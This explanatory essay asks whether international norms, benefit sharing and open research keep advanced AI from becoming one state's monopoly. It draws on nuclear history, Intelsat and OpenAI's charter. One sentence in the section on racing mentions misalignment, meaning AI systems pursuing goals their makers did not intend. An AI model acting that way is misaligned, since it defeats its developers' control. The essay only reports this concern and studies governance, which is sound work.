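# Whether International Norms and Institutions Keep Advanced AI from Becoming a National Monopoly

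## What a national monopoly over advanced AI would be

Advanced AI means the most capable artificial intelligence systems of the day and the stronger ones that developers are trying to build. Much of the writing on its politics concerns future artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all economically valuable work at least as well as people. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Few countries have companies that make one. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reported that, as of January 2025, these were mainly the United States and China, while companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were pursuing the same capabilities.

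A national monopoly would exist if only one state, or firms it controls, could build the most capable AI and decide who may use it. The definition includes firms because private companies build most frontier models. Foreign governments may not distinguish much between a state and its companies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites research finding that Chinese military researchers, when discussing AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman program for the board game Go, treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

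People disagree about whether international norms and institutions could make a national monopoly over advanced AI less likely. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) reports general agreement on defining a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Here the actors are states and AI developers, and the standard need not have legal force. Some people argue that open research, shared ethical standards and agreements to share benefits spread advanced AI beyond the country that develops it first. Others argue that a leading state will keep the capabilities that matter, regardless of what it has signed. The two sides sometimes misunderstand each other because "monopoly over AI" can refer to control of quite different things.

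### Knowledge, compute, weights and permission

Knowledge of how to build advanced AI, which includes algorithms, training methods and researchers' experience, is probably the hardest of the four to keep within one country. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, points out that software and algorithms are non-rival goods, meaning that one lab can use an idea without leaving less of it for others. Bostrom also lists the ways ideas were leaving corporate labs at the time: conference talks, papers posted online, released code, and staff and interns who changed employers. A government that wanted to keep the knowledge to itself would have to block all of these.

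Compute consists of the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Unlike an idea, a chip cannot be used at full capacity by two countries at the same time, and customs officers can stop it at a border. Governments usually restrict access through export controls, laws that require a government licence before anyone supplies a technology to foreigners. But the chip supply chain crosses many borders. As Dennis and colleagues note, the United States has had to coordinate its chip controls with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a monopoly on compute would depend partly on allies' consent.

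Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training or even understanding how the developer did it. A developer can guard the weights or publish them. Microsoft (2026) describes open-weight models as models anyone can download, inspect, modify and run on their own infrastructure. Publication is close to irreversible because nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded.

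Most users have permission to use a model but do not hold its weights. They send requests to a model on the provider's computers through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. The provider can refuse a customer or a whole country. In January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Syria or Venezuela. A government can also take over the decision about who gets access. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

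A state can lose its monopoly over one part of advanced AI and keep the others. Publishing research teaches other countries the methods but doesn't give them the chips. Releasing a model's weights gives them a copy of that model, but not the capacity to train its successor.

### Wide use under national control

Suppose a hospital group in Brazil rents an American model to summarise patient records, and schools, banks and ministries in a hundred other countries rent the same one. This is distributed use, meaning that people, firms and governments in many places can use advanced AI, whether or not they can build it. However, the weights stay in data centres that are subject to American law. The hospital has revocable access, which the provider or the provider's government can switch off. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) recounts how this happened in June 2026,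 when Anthropic shut down two models for all users after a US order to bar foreign nationals from them. If the hospital ran an open-weight model on its own machines, it could keep working through such a shutdown, though it would still depend on someone else for the next version.

The number of users or countries served is a poor measure of who controls the technology. Heavy use may even strengthen that control. Haefner (2026), in *AI's biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency*, warns that too many executives choose AI models without asking who ultimately controls them. Dennis and colleagues similarly warn that a state that has planned around shared AI and then loses it can end up more vulnerable than it was before. Such a state lacks AI sovereignty, the ability to obtain, run and govern AI without another state's permission.

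### How norms are supposed to prevent a monopoly

Supporters of norms argue that shared expectations change what developers and governments do, which spreads knowledge, systems or money more widely. A leading state would then find it harder, or less worthwhile, to keep advanced AI for itself. Supporters describe three ways this could happen.

Open research is the most direct. If everyone has the same algorithms, Bostrom reasons, the main differences left between developers are compute and data. More of them can then field systems close to the best, and it becomes less likely that any one of them monopolises the benefits. Secrecy has the opposite effect because it rewards size. Bostrom illustrates this with a small model. Suppose that AGI requires *k* key ideas and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. In a closed world, a group of *n* researchers must find every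 idea itself, and its chance of doing so within *y* years is

(1 − e^(−*rny*))^*k*.

The exponent *k*, the number of ideas a project needs, puts small groups at a disadvantage. If a project needs three ideas and a lone researcher has roughly a 10% chance of finding each, a team of ten has about 290 times the lone researcher's chance of finding all three. If everybody publishes and the winner only has to add the last idea to a common stock, a team's chance grows roughly in proportion to its size. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, but it shows why closed development would favour a large national project. However, if chips are already plentiful and only one idea is missing, openness makes it more likely that some small group develops advanced AI first and gains control of the future. Where chips are scarce, open research mostly shifts the competition from ideas to compute,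 which governments can partly control.

Ethical standards work through reputation. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that people recognise a breach of a norm by the disapproval or stigma that follows. For example, US officials felt a need to explain why they had to keep using land mines in South Korea, which they would not have had to do without a norm against the mines. Similarly, a government that has endorsed the principle that AI should benefit everyone has to justify hoarding it, both to allies and to critics at home who can quote the principle back. That pressure may not be enough to change a decision. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, written after the restrictions of June 2026, Matthew Ferren urged Washington to keep allies on board and maintain trust in American AI. This concern is about reputation, but a good part of it is the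 ordinary commercial worry that customers will go elsewhere.

Benefit sharing covers arrangements that give other countries AI resources, access to AI systems, or part of the profits. It is meant to change the incentives of states that are behind. A government that expects to be shut out has a strong reason to race. If it has a credible promise of useful technology and a share of the gains, losing the race would hurt it less, and Dennis and colleagues suggest that it may do better by cutting its own AI investment than by risking a winner-takes-all contest. The leading state can trade access for cooperation on safety standards, which makes exclusion less attractive to it too.

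Supporters of benefit sharing do not always spell out that it could leave a monopoly on building advanced AI intact, and even make that monopoly easier for other countries to accept. A country that gives up its own AI programme in return for a share of the benefits gains more use of advanced AI but becomes less able to build it. Sharing can also backfire. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap so much that a lagging state joins a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

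### Why a leading state might withhold AI anyway

The counterargument starts with what motivates states. *The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer, 1994) sets out the realist view that no authority stands above states, each can harm the others, and none can be sure what the others intend. Realists conclude that states must watch their relative power if they want to survive. They think institutions reflect the distribution of power and have minimal influence on what states do. They accept that states often cooperate but deny that cooperation can override competition for security.

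Advanced AI looks like the kind of technology states would compete over hardest. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, argue that it has already gone from commercial software to a technology that governments view as a strategic national asset. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) considers an AI-discovered "superweapon" that could give one state a strategic monopoly. The economic stakes could be as large if a lead became entrenched. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models this possibility, in which rivals could no longer close the gap through investment, imitation or policy.

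A leading state also has the means to keep a monopoly. It may fail to contain the knowledge, but its laws can reach data centres, guarded weights and the companies that grant access. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, observe that governments already control AI's spread tightly because it has both civilian and military uses. Dennis and colleagues, who are sympathetic to sharing, concede that sharing may be most contentious when AI capabilities are most strategically important. If so, norms against a monopoly would be weakest when one would matter most.

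*The Closing Window* (2026), which deals with agreements to restrain AI development, argues that a reluctant state will keep its word only if it believes others will detect violations and respond with consequences. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made the same point formally in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, modelling two countries that each charge a tariff of 100% and sign a treaty to lower it. Each gains from the treaty but can gain more, for a while, by cheating. For a cut of 5%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to keep both compliant. No threat, even of permanent retaliation, can sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Deeper commitments therefore need stronger punishment to sustain them, and a non-binding norm is backed by little except disapproval.

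Foreign aid gives some idea of how much disapproval changes what states do. Rich countries have long had a United Nations target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid. Dennis and colleagues report that five of 31 countries exceeded it in 2023. Aid is a small commitment with no great military significance, so states seem even less likely to keep a promise to hand over a decisive technology.

Still, the two positions overlap. Mearsheimer allows that institutions matter "on the margins", and few supporters of norms would expect a declaration to make a state give up a war-winning weapon. Both sides can expect states to share when they have little to lose by it. They disagree about whether norms ever lead a state to share something when it would lose a lot by doing so.

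### What would count as evidence

Neither signing a treaty nor complying with it shows that the treaty changed a state's behavior. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a school board member who has cut orchestra rehearsals. He attends concerts in two districts, counts equally few wrong notes in both, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music. Governments choose treaties in the same way, often promising little more than they were going to do anyway. The relevant measure is therefore the *depth of cooperation*, which Downs and colleagues define as how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

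The reasoning about treaties that reduce things like tariffs and weapons also applies to sharing advanced AI. A norm has worked only if a state shared something it had reason to keep and commerce or rivalry does not explain the sharing equally well.

Some very visible acts of sharing are very weak evidence that norms are at work, because a government or company with no interest in the common good might have done the same. An article in Lawfare compares China's open-weight models to the subsidised telecom equipment that Chinese firms supplied abroad twenty years earlier, as a nearly free product that helps its supplier enter a market. Microsoft's letter defends American open weights by arguing that a strong, open ecosystem is how the United States will lead in AI. Both kinds of release put real capability into foreign hands, so they are evidence about how widely AI is distributed, but they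 reveal very little about why it was shared. A more convincing case for norms would be a government that released weights or chips against the advice of its own security officials, at a commercial loss and with no rival to undercut, and whose internal records showed officials citing an earlier commitment.

The test is strict, and it depends on a guess about what a state would have done otherwise, which Downs and colleagues admit can only be crude. It may also miss the most successful norms. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that people can take a norm so much for granted that obeying it provokes no reaction. An outsider could mistake such obedience for self-interest. A norm that fails the test may therefore still have influenced the state.

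### Whether wider distribution is desirable

None of this settles whether a monopoly would be bad, since someone could believe that norms spread advanced AI and still wish they did not.

The most obvious worry is misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which favours responsible openness, argues that the spread of open-weight models is accelerating both opportunity and risk. Dennis and colleagues list intrusive surveillance and help with biological weapons among the dangers. A provider can cut off a dangerous customer, but nobody can cut off a person who already has the weights. This protects the Brazilian hospital from Washington, but it would also protect a terrorist.

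Distribution can also speed up racing. Bostrom imagines a developer that needs six more months to make a finished system controllable. It can take that time if it has a comfortable lead, but if several rivals are close behind, the delay may simply hand the lead to the least careful of them. For similar reasons, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* says one advantage of a monopoly on AGI development is that it could leave more time to manage misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend.

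But a national monopoly also carries the danger of concentrated power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) found that merging all Western efforts into a single project would probably reduce racing among Western companies, but that the effect on the race with China is unclear. A merger would also give the rest of the world less access to advanced AI and raise the risk of a coup. The paper tentatively concluded that centralisation is probably bad on balance, and warned against being very confident that it would be good.

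## Nuclear energy and satellites: earlier attempts to share a strategic technology, 1943 to the 1970s

In the decades after 1943, the United States led the world first in nuclear energy and then in communications satellites, both of which mattered for war and trade. Each time, American officials had to decide how much to share, with whom and under what rules. Other countries broke the nuclear monopoly before any international agreement did. The satellite agreement did spread control, though on terms that initially suited the United States.

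### Britain and the McMahon Act

Britain started the first concerted programme to build an atomic bomb. It then moved its experts into the American Manhattan Project as a junior partner (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). In December 1942 President Roosevelt agreed to restrict what Britain received. One argument for the restriction, according to the encyclopedia article *Quebec Agreement*, was that the Americans were doing "ninety percent of the work". In February 1943 Churchill was asking Washington to resume cooperation, as the State Department's *List of papers* shows.

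The two leaders repaired the partnership in August 1943 with a one-page deal, the first agreement to share nuclear technology. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) gives the full text. Neither country would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain accepted that the US president would decide what commercial benefit it got after the war. In return, scientists working on the same problems would exchange everything, although a joint committee would regulate what they shared about building large plants. The agreement also kept the technology from other countries, since neither side could pass information to third parties unless both agreed.

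Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 to continue full collaboration after the war, and in November 1945 President Truman signed a memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers calling for "full and effective cooperation". Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes how Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and asked for help. American officials doubted the wisdom of helping to build such reactors in a country so exposed to attack. They also worried that they would have to register any new agreement with the United Nations, which might upset the talks there on controlling atomic energy. Prime Minister Attlee protested that Britain had given up its own wartime work and was entitled to the information. Truman replied that "full and effective cooperation"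 covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed.

Congress wrote the refusal to share into law in August 1946. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, usually known as the McMahon Act after Senator Brien McMahon, gave a government commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country. It barred any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Act made no exception for Britain, though it provided that a later treaty would override any conflicting part of the Act.

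The encyclopedia entry *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* reports that senators had not seen the Quebec Agreement, and that McMahon told Churchill in 1952 there would have been no such Act if they had. That would make the cut-off partly an unintended result of wartime secrecy, but Truman's officials had seen the agreement and were already refusing to share plant designs before the Act passed. The same entry attributes Britain's decision to develop its own weapons to the Act. The Act surely added to British resentment, but Britain's plutonium programme predated it.

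Britain gained more from its uranium than from any of the agreements it had signed. A stopgap arrangement of July 1946 split new ore equally between the two countries, so ore piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. In late 1947 the United States reopened talks to obtain the British stockpile and a satisfactory share of ore from the Belgian Congo. The January 1948 arrangement gave the United States most of the available ore and allowed the two countries to exchange information in nine areas. Arneson conceded that the Americans still shared less than Britain wanted because of the 1946 Act.

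### The Baruch Plan

While it was turning Britain away, the United States was offering to give up the bomb. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson to work out a policy on international control. Acheson's committee handed the drafting to a panel led by David Lilienthal, head of a public power authority, with J. Robert Oppenheimer as its physicist. The State Department's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) lists the other members as coming from companies including Monsanto and General Motors.

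The panel rejected a ban on the bomb enforced by inspectors. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, quote its unanimous finding that a system relying on inspection offered "no prospect of security". National rivalry worried the panel as much as the technical difficulties did. It proposed replacing the American monopoly with an international one, held by an Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, from uranium mining onwards. This would have made inspection easier, because only the Authority could run plants that made bomb material, and inspectors who found anyone else running one would not have needed to establish its purpose.

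Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier and adviser to presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch made one major change, insisting on fixed punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had avoided the subject of enforcement so as not to suggest distrust of the Soviet Union. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. It would release technical information in stages, most of it only after states had ratified the treaty.

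To Moscow, this looked like a request to submit to control first and trust the Americans to disarm later. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and introducing measures to enforce the ban afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. Even delegates who applauded Baruch's speech privately called its veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *international faces to the sun*. Neither side changed its position in the next six months, and the Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted on 31 December 1946.

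Better drafting might not have saved the plan. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. American officials feared Soviet troops in Europe and would not give up the bomb without controls they trusted. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail, and that American support for international control was often tenuous or cynical. Still, they consider it a rare moment when influential people in the state that held a monopoly seriously considered giving it up. Supporters of norms can fairly cite this episode,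 in which the ideas of a few scientists became official American policy within months, although American policy alone could not produce a treaty.

### How the nuclear monopoly ended

Baruch had told the United Nations that another country starting from scratch might need several years to make a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, about three years later. Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports that Toby Ord sees this as a warning that key ideas would leak from an AI project too, even with security as tight as at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Britain tested its own bomb off Australia in October 1952. By then, the American monopoly had ended through espionage, imitation and national effort, not because any country had kept a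 promise to share the bomb.

Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that the United States might have used its years as the only country with the bomb to establish lasting dominance, but did not. They see no reason to expect the same restraint from whoever develops transformative AI.

American law loosened as other countries caught up. In October 1951 Congress passed *Public Law 235* (1951), which allowed the government to communicate certain restricted data to other nations. Congress made a larger change for Britain in 1958, when it permitted exchanges of weapon design information with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own nuclear weapons. Only Britain, which had tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, qualified at that point. The two countries signed a Mutual Defence Agreement in July 1958, which restored much of their wartime partnership. Britain regained access largely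 by building what the United States had refused to share. The agreement did share a decisive military technology, but only after the United States had lost its monopoly on it.

### Atoms for Peace and the non-proliferation bargain

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a different approach to the United Nations, called Atoms for Peace. It dropped the idea that an international body should own dangerous plants. Instead, countries with nuclear material would contribute some of it to an agency that would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. The encyclopedia article *Atomic Energy Acts* notes that by 1954 the president, the Atomic Energy Commission, scientists and industry all wanted Congress to amend the 1946 law to speed commercial development. The new Act, as reproduced in the legal database Casemine, kept the ban on sharing restricted data with other nations but added an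 exception for exchanges authorised by law.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. The forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan* fairly calls it "much weaker" than the authority diplomats had discussed in 1946. The agency helps countries use nuclear energy, and its inspectors check that countries do not divert material to weapons, but states own and run the plants.

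The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, turned this mixture of help and inspection into a bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and committed all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for that purpose. No single state had a monopoly on nuclear weapons by then, and the treaty gave legal standing to the five that had tested them before 1967. These states could keep their weapons but undertook to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The treaty therefore widened the use of nuclear technology while restricting who could build weapons.

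*The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), uses a model of a technology race to explain why a country might accept help with power stations in place of a weapon. The leader can try to keep a lagging rival out of the race. Paying the rival in instalments fails because the rival can foresee that the leader will stop paying once it is far enough ahead. A lump sum fails because the rival can take the money and race anyway. Sharing technical knowledge works better because it keeps the rival close enough to start racing again if the leader stops sharing. When the prize for winning is large, a bargain is possible in the model only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

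The record since then looks good for the treaty. In 1963, President Kennedy had warned of a vast increase in nuclear-armed states within a decade. Stafford and Trager estimate that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and count nine that have. They think civilian nuclear help mattered in persuading Egypt and Ukraine to go without the weapons, but they also mention the protection offered by nuclear-armed allies. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that the great powers, whose advantage the treaty preserved, threatened states that did not comply. Hatz reports a similar argument from Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from keeping others out. Nobody can say how many of the 31 or so countries that abstained would have done so without great-power enforcement.

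In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor near Bombay, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. Indian scientists separated plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel and exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert in May 1974. The government called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". India had not signed the NPT, so the test is stronger evidence against the loose promises of Atoms for Peace than against Article IV, which came with inspections. But the test also exposed a problem with the bargain itself, because in Stafford and Trager's model sharing restrains the leader by leaving the recipient able to resume the race, and India had received that ability and used it. Supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules, and civilian technology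 became harder to get.

### Intelsat

Sharing worked better with communications satellites. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat, an international organisation that owned and ran a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how members invested capital and paid for the service they used. In return they received a financial return, free access to the technical information, and contracts if their firms could compete on price and quality. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system.

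The founders allocated votes according to each member's use of the system, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long domestic calls, so calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico enlarged the American share. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and a limit on new members' shares guaranteed that it would never fall below 50.5%. It could therefore block any decision, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together held only 8.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For budgets, contracts and launches, the additional requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days, so those three countries could help the United States override a European veto. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

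No foreign government forced the United States to share. It had the money and technology to build a satellite system alone, and the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival network but concluded that they could not. The US government wanted a quick success in the space race, which it was losing, and it wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did. It also wanted to head off the telephone company AT&T, which was planning a network that would mostly have served rich countries. A system that looked purely American would have been poor propaganda, and the system also needed foreign ground stations and radio frequencies, which other governments had to approve.

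The Americans got early control in exchange for agreeing to renegotiate later. Everyone expected the US lead to shrink, and American negotiators tried to prolong the interim terms as long as they could. Talks on permanent terms began in 1969 and produced a text in May 1971, which took effect in February 1973. The new agreement capped the American share at 40% regardless of how much the country used the system, set a procedure for separate regional networks, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat in a transition that lasted until 1979.

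Here an agreement did make a leading state give up control of a strategic technology, though only the civilian part, and only after the decisions that state cared about most. The United States lost a guaranteed majority, which has some significance by the standard that Downs and colleagues set. But it had already chosen the type of satellite it wanted and achieved global coverage in time to broadcast the Moon landing. Its armed forces kept separate systems for classified traffic, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from them.

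### How far the comparisons fit AI

Private companies do most AI development, whereas governments controlled and paid for early nuclear technology. Truman could at least offer the bomb, because the American state owned it. A president who wanted to share AI on the same terms would have to buy it, order companies to hand it over, or persuade them. The satellite comparison has the same weakness, since the US government had developed much of the early technology and owned all the launchers. Emery-Xu and colleagues see an advantage in private ownership, because courts and regulators, even in countries with no frontier developers, can fine a company that breaks the rules, while states often break treaties without being punished. They add that this advantage may not last if governments start to take over AI.

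The nuclear comparison is weakened further because AI models are easier to copy than bombs. Someone who stole the design of the bomb still needed uranium and enormous plants to process it, which gave inspectors something to watch. Using a stolen or published AI model takes far less. Training a new one still takes many specialised chips, so proposals for nuclear-style controls on AI tend to focus on chips. Forethought argues that the chip supply chain would give American allies more bargaining power over AI than the Europeans had over satellites in 1964, because the United States never needed its allies' technology for satellites. Several proposals for AI bodies borrow from these precedents. A 2026 Forethought plan, for example, would give the United States 52% of the votes in an Intelsat-like project.

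The hardest difference to overcome is that civilian and dangerous uses are less distinct in AI than in nuclear energy. Baruch admitted that the line between dangerous and harmless nuclear activities was not "hard and fast", and India later crossed it, but a country can generate nuclear power without owning a warhead. With AI, the capability that helps civilians can itself be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company whose researchers had AI search for toxic molecules. Within hours it found 40,000 candidates, many of them predicted to be far deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Under an AI version of Article IV, the leading states would therefore have to either hand over something close to a weapon or share the benefits without the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest the second, with other countries using AI through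 services that the leading states control. Their access would be revocable, like the access Brazil's hospital already has.

Once each superpower could retaliate after a surprise attack, additional nuclear weapons added little, and limits became easier to accept. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious similar point at which further advances in AI would add little. If there is none, the leader in AI would have no natural moment to stop and bargain.

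Hatz thinks critics of the analogy make too much of such differences, because it is useful even to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. That seems right about cases where the analogy fails, but it gives less support to anyone who wants to copy the NPT because it worked.

### Whether great powers give up weapons they cannot replace

Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers had restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Smaller states have accepted such limits, but they could often rely on a great power to protect them.

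Three treaties look like exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapon, but its major signatories already had nuclear weapons, and British analysts thought germ weapons had a "negligible additional deterrent effect" beyond those. The convention had no means of verification, and the Soviet Union violated it flagrantly. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to station nuclear weapons in space, which few people at the time thought would be militarily useful, and it left states free to develop the technology. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences that did not work well enough to change the balance between the superpowers, and the United States withdrew when they began to look viable.

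This argument is weakened by relying partly on hindsight. When states agree not to develop a weapon, its worth is never tested, so it is easy to conclude later that they gave up little. The Soviet Union evidently thought biological weapons worth a large secret programme even though it had thousands of nuclear warheads. The finding also concerns limits on what a great power builds, and a state that refused any such limit might still share some of the results, as the United States did with Britain in 1958. But if a leading state gave up a decisive advantage in AI because of an agreement, it would be doing something for which Emery-Xu and colleagues could find no clear precedent.

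## Open AI research and the claim that it prevents monopoly, 2015 to 2022

In the mid-2010s, the companies with the strongest AI research, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, published most of it, often as preprints (papers posted online without waiting for peer review). No law or treaty required this. Some people in the field came to see this openness as protection against monopoly. Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that AI safety researchers disagreed about how open the field should be, but thought many people were right to fear concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values.

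### Why companies published

Publishing often served a company's own interests. Researchers build their reputations on published work, so the best of them, especially young ones with the most to prove, prefer employers who let them publish. Bostrom points out that this gives a company a reason to avoid trade secrecy whether or not it cares about the general welfare. Publishing also brings prestige and lets managers compare their teams' work with outside standards. A company can profit from an idea it gives away if it owns something the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that already owns hard-to-reach ore and invents a way to extract it. For an AI company, the equivalent asset might be its data centres or existing customers.

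The custom of publishing research openly came from universities. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described a "communist norm" under which a scientist's findings belong to the community and the scientist keeps only the recognition, which goes only to whoever publishes first. Publishing early therefore secures credit for one discovery but may help rivals make the next. In 1610 Galileo avoided this problem by announcing his observation of what turned out to be Saturn's rings as an anagram, which proved his priority without telling rivals what he had seen. The physicists Schawlow and Townes seem to have lost the race to build the first laser partly because publishing their theory spurred on other teams.

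### When researchers share and when they hold back

Philosophers have modelled this choice to find out whether scientists share because of a norm or would do so anyway. Heesen (2017) argues in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* that they often would share anyway. In the model, scientists compete on a project with several stages that must be completed in order. Whoever finishes a stage can publish it and take the credit, or hide it and start on the next stage before anyone else can. Publishing a later stage also earns the credit for any earlier unpublished ones. Heesen proves that if the credit for each stage is proportional to its difficulty, or more generous for earlier stages, scientists who care only about credit will publish every result as soon as they have it, because hiding a result reduces the credit they can expect.

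The incentive to publish can disappear when the last stage earns too much. Suppose two equally fast teams face two equally hard stages, worth 10 points and 90 points. A team that finishes the first stage and publishes gets 10 points and an even chance of the other 90, an average of 55. If it hides the result, it has an even chance of finishing the second stage before its rival finishes the first, which would earn it all 100 points. If the rival catches up and publishes, the team still has an even chance of the 90. Hiding therefore earns 72.5 points on average. With two teams and two stages like these, hiding earns more on average than publishing when the last stage is worth more than twice the first.

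*Openness Norms in AGI Development*, an online essay, argues that a race to AGI would probably not meet Heesen's condition, because the team that completes the final step may capture most of the value even if that step was no harder than the others.

Strevens's *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* starts from the view that each scientist does better by keeping unfinished work secret, although all of them would gain if everybody shared. They should therefore be willing to sign a contract that enforces sharing. For example, if two labs each have an independent 50% chance of eventually making a discovery, and equal chances of being first if both would make it, each lab wins 37.5% of the time and nobody makes the discovery 25% of the time. If pooling their information raises each lab's chance of eventual success to 80%, each wins 48% of the time without losing ground to the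 other, and the chance that nobody succeeds falls to 4%.

But pooling also raises the rival's chance of winning from 37.5% to 48%. A scientist can accept that, but a government might think a rival's AGI at least as bad as its own would be good, and would then gain nothing by signing. Agreement is also harder to reach if one lab would learn more from the exchange than the other, and people who lead successful labs tend to believe they are ahead. For a race with a single enormous prize, both models therefore predict secrecy unless someone can enforce sharing. A contract to share only safety research has better prospects, according to the essay on openness norms, because it would do little to change who wins.

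### OpenAI's founding statement and Charter

OpenAI tied open research to the fear of monopoly more explicitly than any other major lab. Its founders set it up in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", and that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. AFP's *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015) quoted the sentence about distribution as ending "as is possible safely", a qualification missing from the version now on OpenAI's website. In an interview that Bostrom quotes, co-chair Elon Musk reasoned that if everyone has AI powers, no small set of individuals can have "AI superpower".

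By the time OpenAI had 60 researchers and engineers, it had changed what it promised to distribute. It now described its mission as spreading "AGI's benefits" as widely and evenly as possible, which it could do while keeping the system to itself. It still published at conferences and released open-source tools.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed itself to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It said it published most of its research at the time, but expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. OpenAI also promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. That would make a race less likely, but it would also leave fewer independent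 projects, which is in tension with the concern about concentrated power.

Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues had similar doubts. Their white paper *Artificial General Intelligence*, from a 2018 meeting attended by staff from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, suggested rethinking openness in research, perhaps through new arrangements for sharing information.

### How openness changes a race

In Bostrom's trade-off, openness makes a single winner less likely but leaves the leader less room for caution. In a close race, the leader may have too little time to pause and may also be unable to accept a safer system that performs worse. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead could use it and stay ahead.

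How openness affects the risk of a *national* monopoly depends on what developers disclose. Bostrom observes that if companies reveal how capable their systems are, their government can more easily tell when to take control. If they publish their science and code, development spreads to more places, including abroad, and any one government has less to seize.

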